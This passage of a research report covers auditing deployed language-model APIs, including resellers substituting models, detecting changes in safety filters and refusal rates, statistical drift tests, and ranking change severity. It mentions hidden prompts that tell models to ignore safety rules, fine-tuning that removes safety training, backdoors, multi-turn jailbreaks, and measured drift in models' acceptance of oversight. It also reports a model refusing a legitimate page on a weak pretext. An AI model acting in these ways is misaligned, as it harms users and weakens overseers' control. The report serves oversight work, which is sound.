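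The audit covered three services, A, E and H, chosen for popularity, public access and range of models. It tested eight models at each, for a total of 24 endpoints, between September and December 2025. The results don't show how common substitution is at the other 14 services.

On AIME 2025, a mathematics contest, service A scored 40 percentage points below the official API for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 39 below for DeepSeek-Reasoner. On questions from US medical exams, Gemini 2.5 Flash got 83.8% right through Google's API and about 37% through each of the three services. On a legal test, it scored 40 to 43 points lower through the services. Service E lost only 2.6 points on average in science and mathematics.

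The safety results differed in both directions. The researchers disguised harmful requests in four ways and had another model score the answers for harmfulness from 0 to 1. With one disguise, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.90 through the official API and about 0.67 through the services, so a researcher using the services would have underestimated the risk. In another test, GPT-5-mini scored higher at service A (0.04) than through the official API (0.02), but both scores are close to zero.

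The researchers then ran LLMmap with newer models added to its database. The table shows the nearest match wherever it wasn't the advertised model:

| Advertised model | Service A | Service E | Service H |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | Match | Qwen2.5-7B |
| GPT-5 | GLM-4-9B | GLM-4-9B | Match |
| GPT-5-mini | Weak match | Match | GPT-5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Match |
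| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Weak match | Match | Match |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Match | Match | Match |
| DeepSeek-Chat | DeepSeek-V3-0324 | Weak match | Gemma 2 9B |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | DeepSeek-Chat | Match | DeepSeek-Chat |

Eleven of the 24 endpoints (45.8%) failed to match. Another three matched the right model, but at more than 1.25 times the distance of the official API. As a second check, the researchers ran Model Equality Testing, which found a difference from the official answers in 40 of 66 comparisons.

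Zhang, Jiang and colleagues describe the fingerprints as "consistent with" substitution because a match makes a particular model more likely but can't prove it was running. They use "deceptive model claim" for a mismatch between the advertised model name and the fingerprint, and say the term doesn't establish the operator's intent. By this definition, a reseller deceived by its own supplier would also be making a deceptive claim.

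This caution is justified because only about half of the 11 mismatches look like a way to save money. Services A and H appeared to replace a "mini" model with a larger model from the same family, and two Gemini mismatches suggest a newer version was used. The name `deepseek-chat` referred to DeepSeek-V3-0324 until August 2025, so service A may simply have been out of date.

The most striking match, the small open model GLM-4-9B in place of GPT-5, is also doubtful. The two endpoints scored only 2 to 8 points below the official GPT-5 on AIME 2025, while Qwen2.5-7B, a model of similar size to GLM-4-9B, got 3.3%. Their fingerprints were much further from the official GPT-5 baseline than a normal match would be. The services may have used a strong model that wasn't in the database, or sent different kinds of question to different models.

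To check their methods, the researchers set up three honest and three dishonest endpoints. LLMmap wrongly flagged 3% of honest samples and missed 5% of substitutions. The test used only substitutes already in the database, so it doesn't resolve the GPT-5 puzzle.

LLMmap correctly identified Gemini 2.5 Flash at all three services, yet the model's medical score fell by more than half. A customer who checked only the model's identity would therefore have accepted all three endpoints. The researchers suspect that the services turned off or limited the model's reasoning to save money.

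Across the 24 endpoints, an endpoint's price relative to the official price didn't predict how much accuracy it lost. Fang and colleagues found a clearer pattern within individual resellers. Among seven resellers that sold Claude Opus 4.6 in two price tiers, KBF flagged the cheap tier at five and the expensive tier at one.

### Ten commercial gateways

A gateway gives customers access to several developers' models through one account. *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (Lin, Wan and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit of ten gateways using a tool called GateScope. The tool sends 55 questions on mathematics, science, recent events and geography instead of asking models to identify themselves, and it requires each answer to list its reasoning steps separately from the final result.

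GateScope records features of an answer, such as whether it is correct, how many steps it has and whether it uses mathematical notation. A separate classifier for each of 24 models predicts whether the answer came from that model. Each classifier can return a negative result, so GateScope can rule out all 24 models. It correctly did so for all five unlisted models that the researchers tested.

They collected 275 answers per model from each gateway. These are some of the shares that GateScope attributed to the advertised model:

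| Source | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official API | 98% | 97% | 97% |
| `z*ng` | 95% | 95% | 97% |
| `l*ub` | 91% | 94% | 58% |
| `o*ub` | 86% | 35% | Not offered |
| `a*yi` | 62% | 48% | 71% |
| `b*ie` | 47% | 13% | 63% |

A gateway can evidently be reliable for one model and not for another. Besides a substituted model, an added system prompt or a limit on reasoning could change the features that GateScope measures, so the 13% result for GPT-5 at `b*ie` doesn't mean that the gateway replaced the model in 87% of requests. Fang and colleagues found no false alarms in 12 checks of genuine models, but they didn't test GateScope with altered prompts and settings.

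Lin and colleagues looked for supporting evidence in long conversations, response times and bills. In a 25-turn conversation, GPT-4o at `a*yi` recalled a user's details at turn 24 in one of five trials, compared with five of five through the official API. The gateway might have used a weaker model or quietly deleted the start of the conversation. Response times at `b*ie` varied much more than usual, which could mean that the gateway was switching between models or that its server was busy.

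The researchers also counted changes in OpenAI's `system_fingerprint` during each conversation. This evidence is weak because Ristea and Mavroudis saw many fingerprints for every snapshot they tested.

The bills are easier to interpret because the gateways publish their prices. For GPT-4o, eight of the ten gateways charged what their prices and reported token counts implied, while `a*ix` charged 7.6% more and `o*ey` 62.8% more. For each of the three models `o*ey` offered in the test, GateScope attributed at least 90% of the answers to the advertised model, so `o*ey`'s customers were probably getting the right model but paying too much for it.

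## Detecting changes in safety settings

Even when a customer is getting the right model, it may refuse requests it answered last month or answer requests it used to refuse. Providers control this behaviour partly through training and partly through safety settings, such as filter thresholds and system prompt instructions. A change to one setting may affect only a few kinds of request, so tests that use ordinary prompts can easily miss it.

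In the customer-service example, lowering the filter's threshold from 0.80 to 0.60 did not change the model, so logprob tracking would not detect it. It can detect an edited system prompt, but it can't show which requests the model now treats differently.

Adding one sentence to a model's prompt can change how often it refuses requests. In *Enmo Safety* (2026), the added sentence told Claude Haiku 4.5 not to refuse requests outside the listed harm categories on general legal or terms-of-service grounds. Refusals of harmless requests fell from 33.3% to 26.7%, while the share of unsafe behaviour stayed at 1.1%.

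The most direct way to detect such changes is to send a fixed set of safety prompts at regular intervals and compare the answers.

### Choosing the prompts

Plainly harmful requests belong in the set, but a model that refuses all of them will probably still refuse them after a small change. Responses to borderline prompts change sooner. If the auditor in the customer-service example had 20 messages that scored between 0.60 and 0.80, the filter would pass all 20 before the change and block all 20 afterwards. With typical messages, she would need about 330 in each period for an 80% chance of noticing the change. An outsider can't see the scores but can write versions of a request that range from harmless to harmful and note where the refusals begin.

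To detect whether a model has started refusing more often, a tester also needs harmless prompts that look dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) mentions XSTest, a public test that uses such prompts.

Single questions don't show whether a model will keep refusing a request. In *BLINDSPOT* (2026), a test of AI agents over many turns, Claude Haiku 4.5 later gave in to 47% of the safety-critical requests it had first refused, compared with 8% for Claude Opus 4.6. An update could make a model more likely to give in later without changing its first refusals, so the set should include some longer conversations.

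*RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying AI systems safely, recommends testing every update on both a permanent set of prompts and a fresh one. The permanent set allows comparison over time. The fresh set can reveal changes on subjects the permanent set doesn't cover, and a provider can't have tuned its model to the fresh prompts in advance.

### Grading the answers

An auditor who records only refusals can badly misjudge a change, because an answer that isn't a refusal may still be harmless. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) sent harmful requests to the model GPT-6-Luna by itself and inside a research agent called DrugAgent. The model refused 46.0% of requests by itself and 8.7% inside the agent, but the rate of harmful answers was also slightly lower inside the agent, at 1.3% compared with 2.7%. When the same paper tested GPT-5.5 with an automated attack that keeps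 rewriting its prompts, putting the model inside a different agent cut refusals from 80% to 6% and raised harmful answers from 2% to 60%. Auditors should therefore count refusals, harmless answers and harmful answers separately.

Many projects detect refusals by searching for set phrases. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) describes AI Watchman, a system that asks models every two weeks to repeat 3,121 Wikipedia pages about social issues. The team read each model's first round of answers and listed phrases such as "I can't repeat". The list caught every refusal in that round, but if an update changed how a model worded its refusals, the system could count them as answers. It also doesn't count evasive replies, in which a model appears to comply but leaves out or replaces some of the text.

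The reasons a model gives for refusing can change how its refusal rate should be interpreted. GPT-4.1 refused 3.9% of the pages and GPT-5 refused 1.2%, which fits OpenAI's statement that GPT-5 refuses less. But 69.8% of GPT-4.1's refusals cited the length of the text, compared with 5.2% of GPT-5's. Without the refusals citing length, both models refused slightly more than 1% of pages, so those refusals accounted for nearly all of the difference. Length wasn't always a convincing reason. GPT-4.1 declined to repeat a page about the persecution of Uyghurs partly on the grounds that it was too long, yet it repeated more than 380 longer pages.

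The grader also has to stay the same. If the auditor uses a hosted model as her grader, its provider may update it, and the refusal rate will appear to change even if the tested model did not. To avoid this, she can store every answer and grade both periods together with a model she runs herself, without telling it which answers are new. The comparison may still be unfair. *RAS* (2026) cites audits in which graders made errors when the tested model changed, so a person should check a sample of answers from each period.

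### How many answers a comparison needs

Suppose the true rate of some outcome is $p_1$ in the first period and $p_2$ in the second. For a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power, the auditor needs roughly this many independent answers in each period:

$$n = (1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

The difference between the rates is squared, so halving it roughly quadruples the cost.

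| Change the auditor wants to detect | Answers per period |
|---|---|
| Refusals of harmful requests fall from 95% to 90% | About 430 |
| Refusals of harmless requests rise from 6.62% to 8.61% | About 2,800 |
| Harmful answers rise from 0.1% to 0.2% | About 23,500 |
| The same rise, with a grader that wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers | About 180,000 |

The rates in the second row come from *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), which measured this rise in unnecessary refusals between Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on ToxiGen, a test of responses to statements about demographic groups. Harmful compliance stayed below 0.12%, so an auditor checking for harmful answers would see numbers like those in the last two rows.

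A grader that wrongly flags only 1% of harmless answers would be very good. Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, compared a small OpenAI model's safety judgments with human labels on two datasets and found that the two matched only 92% and 93% of the time. Some disagreements may be human mistakes, but errors near this rate would hide a change of a tenth of a percentage point.

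Harder prompts, such as disguised harmful requests, make a rise in harmful answers easier to detect. If disguised requests get harmful answers 10% of the time and an update raises this to 20%, about 200 answers per period are enough to detect the change. The result measures the model's resistance to those disguises, which may change without affecting ordinary users.

When a test set is small, one missing result can change a decision. In *Enmo Safety*, a program checked each proposed clause and rejected any that increased unsafe behaviour. It initially rejected the clause that reduced unnecessary refusals because a platform error had deleted one result, and one unsafe case out of 89 counted as worse than one out of 90.

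Using the same prompts in both periods also lets the auditor compare them one by one. *RADE* measures the share of prompts whose outcome flips, for example from a refusal to an answer:

$$D_{t,t+1} = \Pr_{x}\big[g_t(x) \neq g_{t+1}(x)\big]$$

Here $g_t(x)$ is the type of outcome that version $t$ gives to prompt $x$. Random sampling also causes flips, so the auditor should check whether more of them go in one direction. Suppose that out of 450 prompts, 20 change from refused to answered and five change the other way. If both directions were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur only 0.4% of the time. Comparing just the two refusal rates, 95.1% and 91.8%, would give a much less convincing p-value of about 4%. Neither calculation would detect a new answer that is more dangerous than the old one, because the old and new responses are both classified as answers.

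### Two rises in refusals

AI Watchman found changes in OpenAI's models that the company hadn't announced. Between August 18 and September 1, 2025, GPT-4.1's refusal rate for pages on Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%. The topic had at most ten pages, so the rise was a net increase of at most four refusals. If four pages changed to refusals and none changed back, chance alone would give a split that uneven one time in eight. The system also tracks 421 topics, and a few would probably jump by chance in any round, so the result is a good reason to investigate but doesn't prove there was a new policy.

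The evidence on abortion is stronger. In early September, GPT-5's refusal rate for this category rose from 0% to 20%, and GPT-4.1's rose to 30% about a week later. Dai and colleagues then sent GPT-4.1 several of the pages another 100 times each. It refused the page "Abortion" 88 times and gave evasive answers the other 12 times, but never refused the unrelated page "Skilled worker". It also refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, after never refusing it in earlier rounds. If the chance of refusal had always been 75%, there would have been less than a 2% chance of GPT-4.1 not refusing that page three rounds in a row.

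Dai and colleagues conclude that refusals probably did increase, which seems right. The evidence would be firmer if they had also sent each page 100 times before the rise. They note that Texas was debating a bill on abortion medication at the time, but they don't know whether OpenAI changed a policy or why.

### A test that can run continuously

An auditor who compares refusal rates every two weeks, with a 5% false-alarm rate per comparison, has about a 74% chance of at least one false alarm in a year if the comparisons are independent. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024; published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025) presents a test that avoids this problem.

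The test scores answers to the same prompts from the old and new versions on a scale from 0 to 1, for example for toxicity. It works like a series of bets. The auditor starts with an imaginary dollar and bets that she can tell the versions apart by their scores. After each prompt, she multiplies her money by

$$S = \frac{1 + \phi(b) - \phi(b')}{e^{\epsilon}}$$

Here $b$ is the old version's score, $b'$ is the new version's score, and $\phi$ is a small neural network that learns from earlier prompts which scores are more typical of the old version. Its values stay between −1/2 and 1/2, which prevents her from losing everything on one bet. The tolerance, $\epsilon$, sets how much change she is willing to accept. The null hypothesis is that the distance between the versions is no greater than this:

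$$H_0:\ \sup_{\phi}\ \mathbb{E}\big[\phi(b) - \phi(b')\big] \le \epsilon$$

The left side is the largest average gap that any permitted network could find. If the null hypothesis is true, no betting strategy makes money on average, and an auditor who starts with $1 has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20. If she raises an alarm only at $20, her false-alarm rate is therefore at most 5%, however often she checks.

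Suppose she scores only whether each version refuses, and $\phi$ is 0.2 for a refusal and −0.2 for an answer. With no tolerance, her money is multiplied by 1.4 when only the old version refuses and by 0.6 when only the new one does. If the versions are the same, these two outcomes are equally likely, and the multipliers average to 1. If the refusal rate falls from 95% to 80%, only the old version refuses on about 19% of prompts and only the new one on 4%, so she will typically reach $20 after about 70 prompts. A tolerance of 0.03 removes about 3% of her money on every bet, so reaching $20 typically takes about 220 prompts.

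Richter and colleagues tried the test on Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B. They fine-tuned each model on unsafe answers to remove its safety training and saved ten versions along the way. With no tolerance, the test detected even the least altered versions in almost 80% of trials, using up to 2,000 answers. It needed fewer answers to detect larger changes.

When each original model was compared with itself in 24 trials, the betting test raised one false alarm for Llama and none for the others. An ordinary statistical test, repeated after every batch, raised two for Llama and two for Gemma. A difference of one or two trials is weak evidence, so the betting test's mathematical guarantee is the better reason to prefer it.

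Choosing a tolerance takes some judgment. For Llama, the researchers measured how far the toxicity scores moved when they changed only sampling settings, including the temperature, and got a distance of 0.0038. With that distance as the tolerance, the test consistently detected five versions that they had fine-tuned on other tasks, but it stopped raising alarms at much higher tolerances.

Richter and colleagues found that random errors in the grader's toxicity scores increased the number of answers the test needed, but detection eventually reached the same level. They warn that the test isn't designed for highly isolated changes, such as a backdoor that responds only to a secret phrase. A filter change on one subject is similarly hard to detect unless the prompts cover that subject.

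### Hidden instructions and harmful fine-tuning

If the model's weights are public, the auditor can also compare an endpoint with a trusted copy. Zhu and colleagues used their rank test to look for hidden system prompts that tell a model to ignore its safety rules. They tested three such prompts on Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B, using only 100 ordinary chat questions per audit. The rank test's power, averaged over every share of affected requests from none to all, was between 0.858 and 0.895. MMD, the test used in Model Equality Testing, scored between 0.753 and 0.816. Scores near 0.9 mean that the rank test rarely missed a hidden prompt unless it affected a small share of requests.

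The rank test also detected fine-tuning on 500 harmful question-and-answer pairs within the first pass through the data. It did the same for 500 harmless examples, so after an alarm the auditor still needs safety prompts to find out whether the model has become more dangerous.

These results probably don't extend to narrower instructions. A prompt that gives a model a new, rule-breaking persona can affect its answer to almost any question. But the instruction that made Grok ignore certain criticism of Musk and Trump would have little effect on its answers to 100 ordinary questions.

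### Updates that change safety by accident

A developer can change a model's safety while trying to improve something else. Richter and colleagues fine-tuned five versions of Llama on other tasks, such as mathematics, translation and describing computer code, and this raised the model's average toxicity. The most toxic version scored higher than a comparison model trained to refuse less. That version's training included detecting stereotypes, which may have exposed it to offensive text, so at least one task was related to toxicity. The experiment measured toxic language, not refusals.

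Quantization can cause similar problems. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (2026) warns in its title against judging a compressed model's safety by the quality of its answers. A host that checks only whether a 4-bit copy still passes mathematics tests could miss a change in refusals. Rounding can also flip individual borderline refusals without making the model less safe overall. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (2026) addresses this by comparing quantization with matched perturbations, a control that a before-and-after test lacks. The choice of inference engine can matter too, as Pape and colleagues found when they attacked the DeepSeek model.

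New releases aren't consistently safer either. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) compared older and newer models from nine product families on the same 40 scenarios. The main misconduct rate fell in five families and rose in four. The only changes clearly larger than sampling noise were increases of 22.8 percentage points for Grok and 14.9 for GPT.

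Refusal rates can rise or fall between model versions. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) found fewer refusals in newer GPT and Claude models and slightly more in a newer Qwen model. The paper's harm scale puts refusals in the least harmful category, so a model that refuses more often can score better even if the answers it does give are no safer.

### Telling a filter from a retrained model

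Once the auditor has found a change in refusals, she can look for its cause by checking which other signals changed at the same time. These are the patterns she should expect:

| Change | Harmless prompts | Safety prompts | Form of the refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker filter | Same answers and logprobs | Fewer blocks in the filter's categories | Fewer error codes or standard messages |
| Stricter filter | Mostly the same, with some new blocks | More blocks in the filter's categories | More error codes or standard messages |
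| Edited system prompt | Often a small shift in logprobs | Changes on subjects the new text covers | Often new wording from the model |
| Retrained model | Shifts in logprobs and often in style | Changes may cover many subjects | Often new wording from the model |
| Different model for flagged requests | Same answers and logprobs | Answers match another model's fingerprint | That model's usual wording |

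Error codes are the clearest sign of a filter. Dai and colleagues received some refusals from DeepSeek and GPT-5 as error messages, while GPT-4.1 always refused in ordinary sentences. They also tested OpenAI's moderation endpoint, a separate service that classifies text. When GPT-4.1's refusals about Israel increased, GPT-5's refusals and the moderation endpoint's flags did not. A change to a filter shared by all three is therefore unlikely, but the results don't show whether OpenAI altered GPT-4.1's weights, its hidden instructions or a filter used only for that model.

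If there are no error codes and the filter's standard message resembles the model's usual refusal, an outsider can't tell from the share of harmful prompts answered whether the filter has weakened or the model has started refusing less. Suppose the filter blocks 90% of harmful prompts and the model refuses 90% of those that get through, so users receive answers to 1%. That share rises to 5% if the provider weakens the filter until it blocks only 50%, or if the filter stays the same and the model's refusal rate falls to 50%. Testing harmless prompts may help, because retraining would probably change those answers too, but the provider could have retrained the model and adjusted the filter on the same day.

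A company that runs its own filter can count the messages it blocks, but that count doesn't include harmful messages that get past the filter, as Sandoval and Topcu point out. Their method uses the filter's internal calculations to estimate separately how many harmful messages it passes and how many harmless ones it blocks. In a simulation that gradually added new kinds of harmful traffic, the method raised an alarm in all 100 runs, typically when the new material made up 11.5% of messages. The method detects changes in traffic, so the company still needs a fixed set of prompts to detect a change in the filter itself.

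## Ranking how serious a change is

A nightly comparison with the manifest may turn up ten changes, and an auditor who monitors a hundred endpoints may get several alarms a week. Few teams can investigate them all, so they need a way to decide which to look at first. Ranking changes by how far they move the model's output is unreliable, because a small shift can be more dangerous than a large one.

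Ranking changes by their average shift in logprobs can place a harmless change above a serious one. Suppose an auditor records logprobs for 1,000 prompts. A new GPU library rounds numbers differently and shifts every logprob by 0.05, which users will hardly ever notice. A week later, the provider deletes an instruction not to recommend drug doses. Logprobs shift by 2 on average for the five prompts that ask about doses and barely change for the other 995. The average shift across all 1,000 prompts is about 5 × 2/1,000 = 0.01, a fifth of the shift caused by the library.

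An average over safety tests can hide a change too. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) describes a preliminary run covering seven kinds of behaviour. The overall score stayed the same, but the model's self-interest and its acceptance of human oversight clearly shifted.

Researchers have proposed ranking changes by measured distance, by which component changed, and by which behaviour changed and what duty should follow.

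### Ranking by distance

The measure $S$ from logprob tracking, the average shift in the tokens' logprobs, already ranks changes by size. But Chauvin and colleagues chose the threshold of 1.0 in their field study to keep false alarms rare, so it doesn't mark the point at which a change becomes harmful.

Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, go a step further and attach a response to each distance. Their framework is for banks that run AI agents, programs in which a model plans and carries out tasks. It converts each agent's written reasoning into a list of numbers and averages these lists over a set of approved examples to get a baseline, $g$. The average over the agent's latest 100 tasks is $p$, and the drift is

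$$D = 1 - \frac{g \cdot p}{\|g\|\,\|p\|}$$

which is 0 when the two averages point in the same direction. The bank sets a threshold, $\delta$, by repeatedly drawing samples from the approved examples and recording how large $D$ gets when nothing has changed. If $D$ falls between $\delta$ and $1.5\delta$, the agent gets a soft flag and keeps running while a person reads some of its recent reasoning. Above $1.5\delta$, or if a soft flag lasts too long, it gets a hard flag. The system then stops the agent and every other agent that depends on its output.

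The samples used to set $\delta$ must be the same sizes as those in production. The noise in $D$ grows with $1/n_1 + 1/n_2$, where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of examples in the two averages. For 500 approved examples and 100 recent tasks, this sum is 0.012. If the bank sets $\delta$ by comparing two halves of its 500 examples, with 250 in each, the sum is 0.008 and the threshold comes out too low. In the simulation, this mistake gave soft flags to about 90% of the unchanged agents in the highest risk tier.

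Sample size also affects the ranking. The highest-risk agents need at least 500 approved examples and had thresholds of 0.020 to 0.022. The lowest-risk agents need at least 50 and had thresholds of 0.045 to 0.054. A drift of 0.04 would therefore stop a highest-risk agent but go unflagged in a lowest-risk one. This gap comes mostly from the noisier baseline that fewer examples produce, not from a judgment about harm. It may still be the right result, since the tiers reflect how much damage an agent could do.

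The evidence for the scheme is thin. Narayanan and Nagaraj tested it on 17 imaginary agents with synthetic data. The seven agents they altered drifted by 3.3 to 8.3 times the threshold, and the ten unaltered ones by 0.6 to 0.9 times. No agent landed in the soft-flag range, so the test doesn't show whether 1.5 is a good boundary.

The framework also suspends the agent, whatever the value of $D$, if the underlying model's version changes or the system prompt's hash differs from the registered one. The hash check would catch the deleted instruction about drug doses, but it would also suspend the agent when somebody corrects a typo in the prompt.

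Severity can also mean how widely a change has spread. Rafael-Palou, Munuera and colleagues (2025), in *Agent-Based Output Drift Detection for Breast Cancer Response Prediction*, simulated a medical model that serves several sites, each with its own monitor. If $d_i$ is 1 when monitor $i$ reports drift and 0 when it doesn't, the severity across $N$ monitors is

$$S_M = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} d_i$$

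Drift at three of four sites scores 0.75. A company that buys one model from several hosts could use the same score to tell a local fault from a general one. But a harmless rounding change at every host would score 1, while a missing safety filter at one of four hosts would score 0.25.

### Ranking by component

Engineers who run cloud servers have the same problem. Many describe their set-up in files for a program called Terraform, which can list every difference between the files and what is running but doesn't rank the differences by seriousness. Bhagvanthakur (2026), in *Demo*, presents tfdrift, a tool that sorts them into four tiers of seriousness according to which setting changed. If several settings change on one resource, the highest tier applies. Bhagvanthakur also tried three tiers, which put access control and capacity together, and five, which people couldn't apply consistently.

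The tiers suggest a similar scheme for AI models. The right-hand column below is one possible translation, which nobody has tested.

| Tier | Settings in tfdrift | Possible equivalent for a deployed model |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | Network access, permissions, encryption keys | Safety filters, safety instructions, tool permissions |
| High | Computing capacity, databases, storage encryption | Weights, precision, routing, retrieval |
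| Medium | Anything without a rule of its own | Serving software, sampling settings |
| Low | Tags and descriptions | Labels and comments in the manifest |

Bhagvanthakur planted 62 changes in a test environment on Amazon's cloud. Showing only the top two tiers cut the alerts by 73%, from 62 to 17. Eight of the 62 changes affected security, and the tool kept seven. The paper reports this as 94%, but seven out of eight is 87.5%. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 47% to nearly 100%, and Bhagvanthakur calls the figure directional. The 73% depends on the mix of planted changes. More than half were automatic adjustments to the number of servers, which a real company might see more or less often.

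The one security change the filter hid was an update to a runtime, the software that runs a customer's code. No rule covered it, so it fell into the Medium tier by default. For AI models, ranking changes to serving software as Medium by default would be equally risky. Anthropic's 2025 rewrite of its token-selection code would have been a Medium change under the scheme above, yet it exposed a serious bug.

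Another limitation is that tfdrift ranks a change by which setting changed, regardless of the new value. Lowering a filter's threshold from 0.80 to 0.60 makes it stricter, while raising it to 0.90 lets more harmful messages through, but tfdrift would rate both changes Critical. Bhagvanthakur lists value-based rules as future work. Such a rule would be easy to write for a numerical threshold, but for a paragraph of a system prompt, somebody would have to test what the new wording does.

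Ranking changes by component also assumes that a change's effects stay within the component. A firewall rule controls a known set of connections, but new weights can alter any answer and even disable a filter that nobody touched. Some safety classifiers read embeddings, lists of numbers that a model computes to represent a text. *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026) points out that a company trains such a classifier on one version's embeddings and then assumes that the next version's will be nearly the same. The paper simulates an update by adding noise to the embeddings or rotating them, and its subtitle describes the effect on the classifiers as a "catastrophic collapse". If an update broke a classifier this way, a record of component changes would show only the new weights, and the classifier's hash would still match.

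The provider can apply this kind of ranking within seconds of a change, without sending any prompts, but an outsider usually can't because she can't see which component changed.

### Ranking by behaviour and duty

Abraham and Bucknall start from what a provider should have to do after a change. They propose three triggers, each with its own duty:

| Trigger | What sets it off | What the provider must do |
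|---|---|---|
| Capability | A benchmark shift above a set threshold, a significant change in refusals on a fixed set of safety prompts, or a new dangerous capability | Repeat the full safety evaluation |
| Drift | A behavioural fingerprint that moves beyond a calibrated threshold over many prompts | Update the documentation |
| Component | Any change to system prompts, classifiers, retrieval, routing, tools, computing budgets or tokenizers | Log and disclose the change within a fixed period |

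One change can set off more than one trigger. The component trigger needs no measurement, so it would catch a deleted safety instruction that no test covered. But its list leaves out serving software, hardware and numerical precision. A change to any of these would count only if it changed a benchmark score, the model's refusals or a fingerprint.

Abraham and Bucknall describe their numerical thresholds as illustrative and leave open how to calibrate them and which behaviours should count. They also expect providers to tune their models to whatever prompts the rule uses while behaviour on other prompts drifts. Rotating the prompts, or giving approved outsiders a secret set, would make that harder. Providers will probably resist the proposal because it would add costs and expose them to more audits, but aviation, pharmaceuticals and medical devices already have formal rules for disclosing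 and retesting changes.

Kaplan's method could supply the missing calibration. He first compares two samples of answers from the same unchanged model to measure how much they differ by chance. He then fine-tunes the model on medical advice, increasing the share of subtly harmful advice in steps, to find how strong a change must be before the test detects it. When the test finds no difference, he reports how large a change it could have missed. A regulator could require the same figures from a provider that claims an update made no difference.

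Two of his three sets of safety questions contain 30 questions, each worded six ways, for 180 prompts per set. Answers to different wordings of the same question tend to agree, so he treats each set as 30 independent observations, not 180. Even so, the test reliably detects shifts of a few percentage points. Most of the noise came from the tested model rather than the AI judge that graded its answers, so adding questions helps more than finding a better judge.

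His most surprising result came from Qwen3.5-9B, a model that can reason before it answers. With reasoning switched on, a few hundred tokens of reasoning hid most of the change caused by harmful training examples. Its answers looked the same as those of a model trained only on correct advice even when three-quarters of its training examples were harmful, and the change became visible only at 90%. With reasoning switched off, the same weights gave steadily worse answers as the harmful share rose.

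A ranking by behaviour can therefore depend on whether reasoning is on, a setting that operators often change to save time or money. A provider could test an update with reasoning on, find no shift and skip the re-evaluation, and a customer who turned reasoning off would get the altered behaviour. Kaplan recommends testing both ways. He used two small open models and caused the drift deliberately, so it isn't clear how often ordinary updates to large commercial models cause shifts that appear only with reasoning off.

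### Five changes under three rankings

Suppose a provider makes five changes in separate weeks and measures each one on its own. It first updates a kernel, the routine that multiplies matrices on a GPU. It then switches to 4-bit weights, deletes one safety sentence from the system prompt, raises the filter's threshold from 0.80 to 0.90, and points an existing alias to a new snapshot.

The provider measures $S$ over a large set of ordinary prompts and applies the soft and hard flags from *Recursive Governance* to the result, with $\delta = 0.08$. It sets the drift trigger at $S = 0.30$ and the capability trigger at a shift of five percentage points in either a benchmark score or the share of harmful test requests that the model answers. That share was 2% before each change. All of these numbers are invented.

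| Change | Distance $S$ | Flag | Component tier | Harmful requests answered | Benchmark score | Triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel update | 0.10 | Soft | Medium | 2% | Same | None |
| 4-bit weights | 0.40 | Hard | High | 3% | Down 2 points | Drift |
| Safety sentence deleted | 0.04 | None | Critical | 8% | Same | Component, capability |
| Looser filter | 0 | None | Critical | 12% | Same | Component, capability |
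| New snapshot | 2.50 | Hard | High | 1% | Up 9 points | Drift, capability |

Ranking changes by distance puts the looser filter last, because ordinary prompts score far below 0.80 and pass the filter both before and after the change. Under this ranking, the kernel update gets a human review, but the two changes that let through the most harmful answers do not. Ranking by component instead puts the filter and the system prompt above everything else.

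The new snapshot is the most useful example of how the rankings differ. It changes the logprobs more than the other four changes combined, yet it gives the fewest harmful answers. The component scheme puts it in the same tier as 4-bit weights. The capability trigger requires a full re-evaluation because the benchmark score rose by nine points. This is reasonable even though refusals improved, since a more capable model may also be better at something dangerous that the safety prompts don't cover.

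The 4-bit weights are the hardest case to judge. The share of harmful requests answered rose from 2% to 3%, well short of the five-point trigger, but if the rise is real, the model now answers 50% more harmful requests. To detect a rise this small with 80% power, the provider would need roughly 3,800 answers before the change and 3,800 after it, compared with about 200 each for the deleted safety sentence. A provider with only 200 test prompts could not reliably tell whether 4-bit weights had made its model less safe.

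A provider that can see its own components is better off starting with the tier, then running behavioural tests on any Critical or High change. An unexpectedly large distance after a Medium change, such as a kernel update, is a good reason to look again because it suggests a bug. An outsider has to start with distance but also needs to run safety prompts regularly, because the looser filter would never set off a distance alarm.

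### What the rules require

Lawmakers have mostly not specified how large a change must be before a provider has to report it. Abraham and Bucknall criticise current rules for using terms such as "material change" and "substantial modification" without tying them to clear limits on behaviour. One exception is the European Commission's guidelines on how the EU's AI Act applies to general-purpose models, which set a limit based on computing power.

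The limit applies to a company that modifies somebody else's model. According to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, such a company becomes a provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative threshold is a modification that uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the company can't know or estimate that figure and the original is a model with systemic risk, the threshold is a third of $10^{25}$ operations instead. A company that becomes a provider this way has duties only for its modification. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says companies will become providers this way only in exceptional circumstances.

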